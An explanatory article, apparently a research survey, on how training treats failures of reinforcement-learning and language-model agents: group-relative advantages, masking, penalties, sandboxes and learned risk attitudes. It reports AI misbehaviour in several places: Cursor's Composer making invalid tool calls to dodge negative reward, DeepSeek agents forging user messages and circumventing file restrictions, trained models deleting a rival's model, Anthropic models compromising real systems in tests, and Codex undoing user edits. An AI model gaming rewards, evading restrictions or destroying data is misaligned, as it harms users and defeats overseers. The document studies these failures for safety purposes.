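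A rare failure can have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 agents each try an action ten times, and its true hazard is 0.1% per try. About ten agents see a failure, estimate the hazard at 10% and give up the action for good. The other 990 initially estimate it at zero and continue, so their estimates gradually approach 0.1%. The average estimate across all 1,000 agents ends up at about 0.2%, twice the true hazard, because the ten that stopped never revise theirs.

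Agents can learn to avoid variable rewards this way even when there is no catastrophe. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied a standard algorithm that usually picks the option with the highest average reward so far and explores at random less and less often. One option always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both options average 0, but the probability that the algorithm picks the constant one approaches 100%.

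The effect can outweigh a real advantage. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated learners choosing between a safe payoff of 1 and a variable one that averaged 1.5. In the long run, a learner prefers the safe option if

α(β + 1) > 2,

where α is the weight it gives to the latest result and β is how strongly it favours the option that currently looks best. With α at 0.5, it turns against the better option once β passes 3. With α at 0.1, this happens only once β passes 19. The threshold of 2 applies to these payoffs and would change with others.

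Haupt and Narayanan prove that two corrections can remove the bias in their setting. The algorithm can give more weight to results from choices it was unlikely to make, or it can add a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Both depend on trying the risky option again, which could destroy the robot.

Denrell and March found that slower learning or a less reliable memory also reduces the bias, but makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. The forgetting that made Lipton and colleagues' agents repeat their failures would therefore help an agent that had given up an action after one unlucky result.

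People who learn from experience more often make the opposite mistake and give rare harms too little weight, according to Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. If a vaccine causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one. People who read the odds instead tend to give rare events too much weight. (A later section considers what language models say about risks they know from text.)

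A bad experience can reverse the usual pattern, but not always for long. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove less riskily for at least two months after a severe collision. Risky driving rose again in the third month, though it stayed below its level before the collision. One explanation is that, unlike the cat, the drivers kept driving, and each safe trip gave them new evidence about the risk.

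## How failures are treated when language-model agents are trained

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that fix software, search the web or operate a computer. The model receives a task, issues commands (known as tool calls) and reads the results. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollout, often by running tests on the finished code, and the training algorithm uses the score to make the model's choices in that rollout more or less likely.

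Ending an episode deterred failure in the robots and game-playing agents above because they estimated the future reward they would lose. Many methods for training language models don't make such estimates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used one, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. Stopping a rollout early then has no built-in penalty, and affects what the model learns mainly through the score the designer gives that rollout.

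### Eight attempts at one coding task

GRPO turns each score into an advantage using this formula, given by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques subtitled "Tricks or Traps?":

advantage = (*score* − *group mean*) / *group standard deviation*.

A positive advantage makes every choice in the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes every choice less likely.

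Suppose a model attempts a coding task eight times. Four attempts pass the tests, three fail, and one passes but deletes files it should have left alone. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If the grader misses the deletion, that attempt also scores 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Its advantage is (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, the same as a clean pass. Training then makes the deletion more likely, along with the good work in the same attempt.

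| Treatment of the deleting rollout | Its advantage | Clean pass | Ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader misses the deletion | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| The designer stops it and scores it 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| The designer scores it −1 | −1.98 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| The designer scores it −10 | −2.62 | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| The designer masks it | none | +0.87 | −1.15 |

(The last row assumes that a masked rollout also drops out of the mean and standard deviation.)

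Stopping the rollout and scoring it 0 gives the deletion the same score as code that doesn't work. A score of −1 separates the two, but training then discourages ordinary failures less, because the group's scores are more spread out.

Increasing the penalty soon stops helping. With this formula, no rollout in a group of eight can have an advantage below −2.65 (−√7). A score of −2 already gives an advantage of −2.32, so a score of −1,000 is penalized only slightly more. At −10, ordinary failures get a positive advantage because they score above the group's average. At −1,000, clean passes and ordinary failures both get about +0.38, and the model learns almost nothing from the group about how to pass. A designer who rates a lost draft at 2 and a wiped database at 1,000 therefore can't convey that difference through the score alone.

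How strongly training discourages the deletion also depends here on how hard the task is, because each rollout's score is compared with those of the model's other attempts. Suppose the designer stops the rollout at the deletion and scores it 0. If the other seven rollouts all pass, its advantage is −2.65. If only one of them passes, its advantage is −0.38. If all seven fail, every score is the same, so its advantage is 0 and training neither discourages nor encourages the deletion.

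Some methods leave out the division. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) only subtracts the average of the other rollouts' scores. For the deleting rollout, scores of 0, −1 and −10 then give advantages of −0.57, −1.57 and −10.57, so a larger fine has a larger effect. The effect is still limited, because the objective in algorithms of this kind does not improve further once an action's probability has fallen by a set proportion in one update. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the division also made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all the scores are the same and dividing by their tiny spread produces huge updates.

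Comparing scores within a group means that adding the same number to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. This removes the earlier problem of negative scores alone encouraging a model to end its rollouts. It also means that a bonus of 1 for every rollout that leaves the files alone has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 1 for the one that doesn't. A penalty for each step would still encourage the model to end its rollouts, since shorter rollouts would score higher.

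### What stopping a rollout still changes

Ending the episode at the deletion removes from training everything the model would have done next. The model might have restored the files from a backup, a skill worth learning if users will sometimes need it. It might also have carried on carelessly, and the training update can't discourage actions that never happened. This may be why Lamb and colleagues' overspending agents did worse when their runs stopped.

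Stopping also makes the rollout shorter, which can change the strength of the update. GRPO averages over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each rollout. If a rollout stops after 2,000 tokens instead of 20,000, each token gets ten times the weight. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and several universities, instead averages over all the tokens in the group, so a token counts the same in a short rollout as in a long one.

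In both cases, every token in a rollout shares one advantage. The deletion may be one command among hundreds, but the update lowers the probability of the useful commands too. Training can separate the deletion from the useful commands only by comparing many rollouts, since the useful commands will also appear in rollouts that score well.

### Running out of time or space

Most published evidence on stopped rollouts concerns those cut off by length or time limits. A model that reaches such a limit may have been reasoning well and has usually done no harm, so these results may not apply to an agent that deletes files.

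The *DAPO* researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones −1. At first, they also penalized answers that the length limit cut off. They argue that this adds noise because it can punish sound reasoning for being long. When they excluded those answers from the training loss instead, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36.

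Pardo and colleagues recommend that when a time limit cuts an episode short, the return should still include the estimated value of the last state. This can't be done in GRPO, which doesn't estimate state values. The nearest substitute is masking, which leaves the cut-off episodes out of the loss.

The *DAPO* researchers then added a penalty that grows with length:

- Up to 16,384 tokens, there is no penalty.
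- From there to 20,480 tokens, the penalty rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Beyond that, it stays at 1.

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, scores 0.5 instead of 1. As with Chane-Sane and colleagues' robots, a small violation is penalized less than a large one, and the penalty starts before the model reaches the limit. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

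Liu and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with answers limited to about 8,000, 16,000 or 20,000 tokens, and found that masking cut-off answers helped a lot at 8,000 but much less at 20,000. At the lower limit, many of the cut-off answers were extended reasoning that was still making progress. At the higher limit, more of them came from the model repeating itself or being unable to stop, so penalizing them would have done less harm.

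Models trained with masking also wrote shorter answers than models trained without it under the 8,000-token limit, and longer ones under the 20,000-token limit. A tight limit favours short answers even though masking puts no penalty on long ones, because only answers that finish within the limit can earn a positive advantage.

Liu and colleagues found that masking limited endless repetition, though it might be expected to have no effect on it. Without masking, answers that repeated themselves and failed to stop made up a growing share of the overlong answers, and masking kept that share low. The researchers suggest that the model gets better at recognizing when an answer is complete if it doesn't learn from cut-off text.

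### The same rule for coding agents

Developers have also used masking to train agents that work through many steps. *DeepSWE-Preview*, the model card of an openly released coding agent, describes "compact filtering", which masks any rollout that fills the model's context (the text it can take in at once), runs for 20 minutes or reaches the maximum number of steps. According to Together AI, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps. That gain reflects the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

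The settings for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super model are similar. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* lists a 200-turn limit, a one-hour time limit and a filter for overlong rollouts. The agent works in an isolated copy of a software project, and its reward depends only on whether its finished code passes the tests. A deletion therefore lowers the reward only if it makes a test fail.

Benchmarks can treat the same event differently than training does. Epoch AI explains that a separate coding benchmark, also called DeepSWE, counts timeouts and full context windows as failures but excludes errors by the model provider or the infrastructure. Training with compact filtering puts no direct pressure on an agent to avoid timeouts.

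### Filtering out unfair penalties

*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes a small research agent with 4 billion parameters and a more extensive set of filters. The developers' reasoning is that a small model is easily damaged by wrong feedback, and that it is simpler to drop a doubtful rollout than to work out which step deserves the blame. They use three filters:

1. *Environment noise.* If a website or tool times out or returns a server error, the failed rollout is dropped or given a neutral score.
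2. *Format errors.* If the model leaves out a bracket in a tool call, say, or repeats itself until the text is cut off, the developers mask the rollout.
3. *Extreme lengths.* Very short successes are dropped because the task was probably too easy, and very long failures because the mistake could be anywhere.

When the developers removed the format filter or the length filter, the agent got worse during training and its choices lost their variety. In earlier work with a somewhat different set-up, they had seen environment noise cause a rapid collapse. They suggest that unfair penalties taught the model to avoid useful exploration and settle into cautious, short-sighted habits. The learning curves fit this explanation but don't test it directly, since other kinds of noisy feedback could also make a model repeat itself.

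With all the filters in place, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on GAIA, a test of research and reasoning, from 60.1% to 63.9%.

### When a filter becomes an escape route

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used a similar filter when training its coding model, Composer, partly on the responses of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

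The incentive arises because the update rule in effect treats a masked rollout as average. The rollout has no effect on the update, just as if its advantage were zero. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a masked rollout counts as 0. A model with a 20% chance of success can expect −0.6 if it tries and 0 if it breaks the call. Trying is the better choice only when the chance of success is above 50%.

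*AgentCPM-Explore* masks much the same kind of error that Composer exploited. Both results can be right, since masking may protect a small model from noise for a while but still leave a loophole that the model learns to use with longer training. A designer could also penalize only the broken call and mask the rest of the rollout, which would close the loophole without penalizing the reasoning before the call.

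Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is often right, but the reward did nothing to limit it, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward. This is a milder form of the freezing seen earlier in penalized agents.

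### Small fines for bad habits

Long-MDR, Tai and colleagues' method, trains an agent to research questions using text and images. A second language model scores its final answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The agent then loses 0.10 for each of these habits:

- giving up after fewer than three tool calls, if the answer is wrong
- using up its allowance of text in a turn without acting or answering correctly
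- repeating stock phrases that show it is stuck, if the answer is wrong
- repeating a search, even if the answer is right.

The agent gains 0.10 for a fully correct answer if the software did not force it to use a tool. If it makes more than one tool call in any round, the whole rollout scores 0.

All other totals have a floor of zero. Without the floor, an agent with a wrong answer and two bad habits would score −0.20, and could do better by breaking the tool-call rule and scoring 0. The floor removes that incentive, but it also means that an agent loses nothing by breaking the rule when it would score 0 anyway. An agent with a perfect answer and the bonus would lose 1.10. As in the coding example, an agent loses more for the same violation when the rest of the rollout has gone well.

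A penalty as small as 0.10 works only if the advantage preserves its size. When two rollouts score 0.80 and 0.78, dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. Yet the grading model's scores for the same answer can easily vary by 0.02. Tai and colleagues' formula preserves the size of the gap, giving +0.02 and −0.02, so a penalty of 0.10 has a larger effect than this noise without outweighing the answer's score.

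They also limit how long a rollout can run. The limit starts at 25 rounds of tool use and rises to 50 and then 75 as the agent improves. Their reason is similar to the one for ending an episode when a simulated character falls. Early in training, an agent that has gone wrong keeps taking useless actions, and collecting the rollouts for each training step can take over half an hour. In a run that allowed 75 rounds from the start, performance was no better at first and later declined. But that run also used guidance from a teacher model throughout, while the main run stopped using it after five steps, so the longer limit may not have caused the decline.

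### Agents that damage their sandbox

Coding agents usually train in sandboxes, isolated environments where their commands can't reach real users' files. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepSeek uses. One unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so accidents that are rare in any one sandbox happen routinely.

Many of the incidents were ordinary mistakes. One agent searched every file on its machine, reached a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate test machine but ran the attack commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there. A third ran a command that prints the same word forever, and the logging software saved tens of gigabytes of output.

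Other damage came from agents looking for answers they weren't meant to have. Some tried to forge messages from the user or replace the program that runs their commands. After the engineers restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction by swapping the contents of two files at a low level. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down.

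DeepSeek's engineers responded mainly with preventive controls. They limit which files and internal channels an agent can reach, even when it has full administrator rights inside its sandbox, and allow network access only to sites listed for each task. Huang and colleagues say these controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering a kernel bug.

Preventing the damage and teaching the model to avoid it are separate problems. If a crash stops the tests from running, the model gets the same signal as for an ordinary failure when the grader gives a 0, but no signal when the software classes the crash as an infrastructure error and drops the rollout. The server-error filter in *AgentCPM-Explore* could drop crashes that the agent caused, since an error code doesn't show whether the server failed by itself or the agent broke it. An agent that was about to fail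 could then escape the penalty by crashing its sandbox, as Composer did by breaking its tool calls.

A crash can also end rollouts that didn't cause it, because containers on the same machine share its kernel. One of DeepSeek's machines can host up to 3,200 containers. The training software has to identify the rollout that caused the crash, because that one shouldn't be masked. The others should be, since penalizing them would add noise.

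### Penalizing harmful tool use

A model rewarded only for passing tests can do damage without affecting its score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Missing Half* by giving eight fairly small models ordinary coding problems with some background added to the instructions, and rewarding them for passing test cases. In one example, a developer called Bob worries that another team's new model will make his work worthless. The model being trained solves the coding problem but also adds a line that deletes the other team's model. The tests don't detect that line, so the solution earns the same reward as one without it.

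Harmful code appeared in 74.4% of training runs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the instructions contained only background information and no hint to do harm. For the other seven models, the figure ranged from 3% to 29%. A run counted if harmful code appeared even once, so the rate per rollout could be far lower. These figures show that nothing in the reward discouraged the behaviour, but not whether training made it more common.

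Some researchers do penalize harmful tool use. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that penalizes any response to a malicious request if it contains the marker for a tool call. The researchers found that a model could still try to use the tools without writing the marker, so they trained a classifier to check that the model had refused. They also taught the agent to ask the user before sensitive operations that might be legitimate, then proceed or refuse depending on the answer.

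In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge model compares whole rollouts, including intermediate tool calls, and gives each a safety score from 0 to 3. It can mark down a rollout that passed its tests but deleted files, which a check on the final answer would miss. The agent can earn up to 2 more for correct formatting, and it loses reward for any turn longer than 400 tokens. At 1,600 tokens, that penalty reaches 3, the full gap between the best and worst safety scores. A safe but wordy rollout could then score no better than a brief, dangerous one.

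OpenAI's Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits made by the user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) says that, to address this in GPT-5.2-Codex, training included a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo them. If training compared rollouts within a group, this reward would in effect penalize those that undid the edits.

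| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |

The scores are improving, but the models differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.01 higher than the model before it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company used the same training for its next coding model and also changed the instructions in its command-line tool so that the model would check with the user about conflicting edits.

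Another advantage of the simulated user is that it creates the dangerous situation often enough for the model to learn from it. Destructive actions are otherwise rare. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a rate of 0.019% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's internal simulations. If training rollouts had the same rate, only about one in ten batches of 512 would contain a destructive action, and even a well-chosen penalty would seldom apply.

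*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers test agents for risky tool use more often than they train agents to avoid it. One such test, ToolEmu, uses a language model to imitate the tools, so dangerous commands have no real effect. A training environment could imitate tools in the same way, so that an agent could make destructive mistakes and be penalized for them without causing real damage.

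More examples of bad behaviour won't necessarily help. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that adding negative examples to the training data, to reduce unnecessary tool calls, worked no better than training on the good examples alone. But the training used a fixed set of examples instead of scoring the model's own actions, and an unnecessary call is much less harmful than a deleted file. Penalties during live rollouts might work better. A fair test would have to train agents that differ only in whether destructive rollouts are stopped, penalised or masked, and count how often each agent does damage.

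## Do learned risk attitudes hold outside training?

During training, a coding agent usually gets a fresh sandbox for each rollout. If it wipes a database, the next attempt starts from a new copy, so the mistake at most lowers its score. In deployment, wiping a user's database may destroy the data permanently.

An agent may act the same way outside training as it did in training, even where failures do more damage. In the toy problem, an agent penalized 10 points for each failure learned to accept a hazard of up to 5%. If it moves without retraining to a setting where each failure does 1,000 points of damage, it will still take a risky action with a hazard of 2%, gaining half a point each time and doing 20 points of damage on average. The highest hazard worth accepting there is 0.05%.

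The opposite hope is that caution carries over to new settings. A model that has learned to be careful with files in a sandbox might also be careful with payments or medical records, because it has learned to be cautious in general and not just with files.

To find out, researchers would have to train copies of a language model that differ only in how training treats failures, then measure how much risk each copy takes on unfamiliar tasks. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from tests of finished models and from attempts to teach models caution directly.

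### Test environments connected to the real world

An agent sometimes reaches real systems when its designers think it is confined to a test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

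To test whether the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic adds that the models only ever tried to solve their exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. It considers such offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

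Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a wider search, in which automated monitors checked transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations. Models had exploited various mistakes in the set-up of their sandboxes, but without compromising systems outside them. None of these incidents shows how the models acquired the behaviour, so they aren't evidence that mistakes without consequences in training lead to harmful ones later.

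Anthropic now also runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes the tests safer, but a model would learn from it only if the interrupted runs, or similar ones, were used to train it.

### Knowing that an action is dangerous

Ignorance rarely explains why a language model does something dangerous. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 runs in which an agent had taken a risky action in ToolEmu, the test with imitated tools mentioned earlier. They turned each run into three tests:

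1. *Knowledge.* The model reads a short summary and says whether the action is risky. In one example, a user's disk is nearly full, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
2. *Identification.* The model reads the full record of the run and answers the same question.
3. *Execution.* The model takes over the run just before the risky action and decides what to do next.

Every model passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests and between 60% and 88% of the identification tests, but only 5% to 26% of the execution tests.

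These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every case came from a run in which some agent had already gone wrong, and a model passed the execution test only if it got the highest possible safety score. A model that labeled every case risky would have passed the first two tests.

Still, the models had knowledge that they weren't using. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test rose from 9% to 54%. When the same model checked each proposed action separately, using an abstract summary of the situation, the rate reached 72%. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers have done most safety training on conversations rather than on tasks with tools, but didn't test this.

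In the study, the gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it was no smaller for more capable models. But the models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether a safe option is available

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested 20 models, some of them more recent. They cut off each of 157 records of agents at work at a critical decision and asked the model for its next action. They also changed one feature of the situation at a time. In one record, for example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original and an intensive-care monitor in a variation.

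In some of the resulting 1,249 cases, the agent has a safe way to do what the user asked. In the others, doing it would cause the harm, so the agent should ask, refuse or suggest something else.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general-purpose open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

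All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to finish. An agent tested only on tasks it can complete safely will therefore look more careful than it is. If the grader rewards only completed tasks during training, every safe response to a request in the last column counts as a failure.

The models' caution also depended on whether anyone could review an action before it took effect. When Shang and colleagues removed the review, 45 of 86 responses that had been safe in the original situation became unsafe. When they instead increased the number of people or things the action would affect, 14 of 78 safe responses became unsafe.

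In one example, models held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent it once the user had approved the transfer in advance and could no longer be reached. Advance approval can look like permission, so this change does more than remove a safeguard, but the data were just as sensitive as before.

Recognizing the danger helped but wasn't always enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, still acted unsafely about half the time when its written reasoning had explicitly described the harm that would follow.

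AURA-Eval tests a single decision, so it can't show how mistakes build up over a long task. Other language models judged the answers, and in a sample of 84 actions, their majority verdict on safety matched the human one 79% of the time. This agreement is too low for comparing two similar models, but the differences in the table are much larger than those between similar models.

### Permission to quit

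An agent that sees no safe way to finish a task can also stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, with 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 scenarios. They used the standard prompt, one that also told the agent it could quit at any time, and one that required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

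The table shows safety scores from 0 to 3 for four of the models.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told it may quit | Told when it must quit | Tasks quit under the last prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, permission to quit raised the safety score by an average of 0.17, and explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. With the explicit instructions, the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. However, GPT-4o's helpfulness fell much more than the average, from 1.16 to 0.85.

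The small effect of permission alone suggests that models strongly prefer to continue. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a "compulsion to act", but they did not investigate where it comes from. Training that rewards only success could produce it. If success scores 1 while failing and quitting both score 0, trying is the better choice whenever there is any chance of success, whatever damage a failed attempt does. A designer could change this by scoring a destructive failure below quitting, but would also have to stop the agent from quitting whenever a task looks hard, as the Composer case in the previous section showed.

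### Do models have a consistent attitude to risk?

If a model's willingness to take risks is a stable trait, training that changes it in one area might also change it in others. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and 100 people on three simulated tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, sorting patients by urgency, and investing money. In each trial, the participant rated the danger and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to bold. The researchers compared choices made at the same danger rating, which let them separate a model's attitude to risk from its perception of risk.

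Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated only weakly (0.33) with the other two.

This is suggestive, but five models is a very small sample, and the agreement is perfect only after leaving out the one model that didn't fit. The ranking also doesn't measure how strongly a model reacts to danger. Sun, Min and colleagues found that this varied from task to task, even for models that kept their place in the order.

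Instructions can considerably shift a model's attitude to risk. In Wang, Li and Chen (2025), *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, models answered a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with one that encouraged risk-taking and 16 with one that urged caution. Further training on choices between gambles changed the models' preferences more reliably than prompts did. Even so, a model could show a quite different attitude from the one it learned in training once a company adds its own instructions.

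### Teaching caution with small gambles

Some researchers want to train models to be generally averse to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for models that value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last. Such a model would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have harmful goals, it might choose a modest payment for cooperating over a small chance of seizing far more.

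This differs from the caution of the agents in earlier sections, which were risk-neutral and played safe only because of what their environment took away when they failed. The target here is a preference that the model would bring to any choice. Researchers usually write it as

*u*(*x*) = −exp(−0.01*x*),

where *x* is an amount in dollars and *u* is how much the agent values it. A half chance of $100 is then worth a sure $38. A half chance of $1 million is worth only about $69, and no larger prize can raise that figure. This is why a small payment could be enough.

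Nobody can afford to train a model with real prizes of that size, so the caution has to carry over from small gambles to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on low-stakes gambles only. At astronomically high stakes, the untrained model chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time. The conference version of their paper gives these rates after training:

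- about 65% when the model learned to imitate worked answers
- about 67% when some of those examples had two or more equally good options
- about 46% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

The stakes in the tests were up to 98 orders of magnitude higher than in training, so the learned risk attitudes transferred a long way. But even the best version failed to choose the safe option about a third of the time. That is a high failure rate for a safeguard when a single wrong decision might cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

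In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the attitude to the model instead of giving it worked gambles. They wrote short "constitutions" of statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with a constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the constitution, and training moved its answers towards the teacher's. The main tests used menus of gambles with numerical probabilities, a format that never appeared in the training questions.

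The results depended heavily on the model family. Two Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as their teachers. Two Qwen models improved much less, although they followed the same constitutions well when the prompt included them. Gemma's choices also carried over strongly from money to computing time, and more weakly to saving lives and to handling a user's money.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the decision, for example by hiding it inside a larger piece of work or having the model act through a tool. The ranking of the training methods changed in these tests. The best Qwen students made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on gambles. With Gemma, training on gambles worked as well as the constitution or better. The researchers picked the best students from 12 versions of each model, which somewhat inflates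 those students' figures.

When there was no menu to choose from, models trained on gambles often reused the answer format from their training and bet the whole budget. Part of what they learned seems to be how to answer a particular kind of question. The larger Gemma student, by contrast, was too cautious on every question designed to check whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

As a side effect, all four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, while traits such as the desire for power changed less. This could reduce caution because, as in the toy problem, an agent whose episodes end at failure accepts a higher risk of failure when it discounts future reward more heavily. But the test questions don't measure a discount factor, so this is only a possible problem.

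These experiments show that training can give a model an attitude toward risk that carries over to some unfamiliar choices. But the models learned it from examples and descriptions rather than from the outcomes of their own gambles, so the experiments don't show whether ending episodes at failures, penalizing failures or hiding them would create an attitude that transfers equally well.

### How a task-only sandbox can undo good conduct

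Later training may undo the caution an agent has learned. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this mathematically. In each situation, an agent can complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that forbids completing it. Many copies of the agent face the same situation at once. The copies that choose the rewarded option multiply, and the rest disappear. People sometimes reward completing the task and sometimes reward following the rule, but a sandbox that checks only whether the task is done always rewards completing it.

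The agent learns by counting. If it starts with no preference, its probability of choosing the task is

(1 + *times the task was rewarded*) / (2 + *times the situation has come up*).

Suppose the situation has come up 100 times among people, who rewarded following the rule every time. The agent then breaks the rule with a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. After 20 more encounters in a sandbox, the probability is 21/122, or about 17%. After 100 sandbox encounters, it is 50%.

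| Earlier cases in which people rewarded the rule | Sandbox encounters until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, for an agent that forgets | at most 7 | at most 5 |

Giving an agent a hundred times as much good experience delays the complete reversal a hundredfold, but the first violation only about ninefold. The figures for first violations also assume a single copy. If 100 copies of an agent with 1,000 good experiences ran at once, the first violation would probably occur within four encounters. The forgetful agent in the last row moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result each time, so its early experience soon stops having an effect.

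Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks on 144 situations, first with human rewards and then in a task-only sandbox. One kind of network learned to predict which option would be rewarded. When it kept training on its whole history, it broke the strictest rules 12% of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. The rate was above 97% after three or four encounters per situation when it trained only on the newest example.

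Another kind of network learned to repeat its own rewarded actions, which is closer to how developers train language-model agents. When trained on its full history, it kept following the strict rules throughout the sandbox phase. But when a task was worth twice as much as any it had met in training, it broke the rule with a probability of 69%, or 83% if it had trained only on the newest examples. Two of the networks that predicted rewards stayed below 10% in the same test, but a third, whose input also marked the situations with strict rules, reached 43%.

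### When one violation ends the deployment

In the model so far, a violation removes only the copies that committed it. A regulator or the developer might instead withdraw every copy after one serious violation. This applies the terminal treatment to the whole deployment, so even a tiny probability of failure matters.

A designer can prepare for this by giving the agent a head start, as though it had already seen people reward following the rule many times. An infinite head start makes the rule a prohibition that no experience can change. The table gives the chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives 139 encounters with the situation. In the middle column, people never want the forbidden action, and a single violation ends the deployment. In the last column, the designer is wrong and people want the action 5% of the time, and the deployment ends if they want it and no copy takes it.

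| Imaginary earlier cases favouring the rule | Survival if the rule is right | Survival if the rule is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Infinite (a prohibition) | 100% | 0.1% |

No setting does well in both columns. Brennan and colleagues recommend imposing a prohibition when the designer is certain of the rule, and letting the agent learn otherwise. If the designer is uncertain and one violation would end the deployment, no design in the model is sure to survive.

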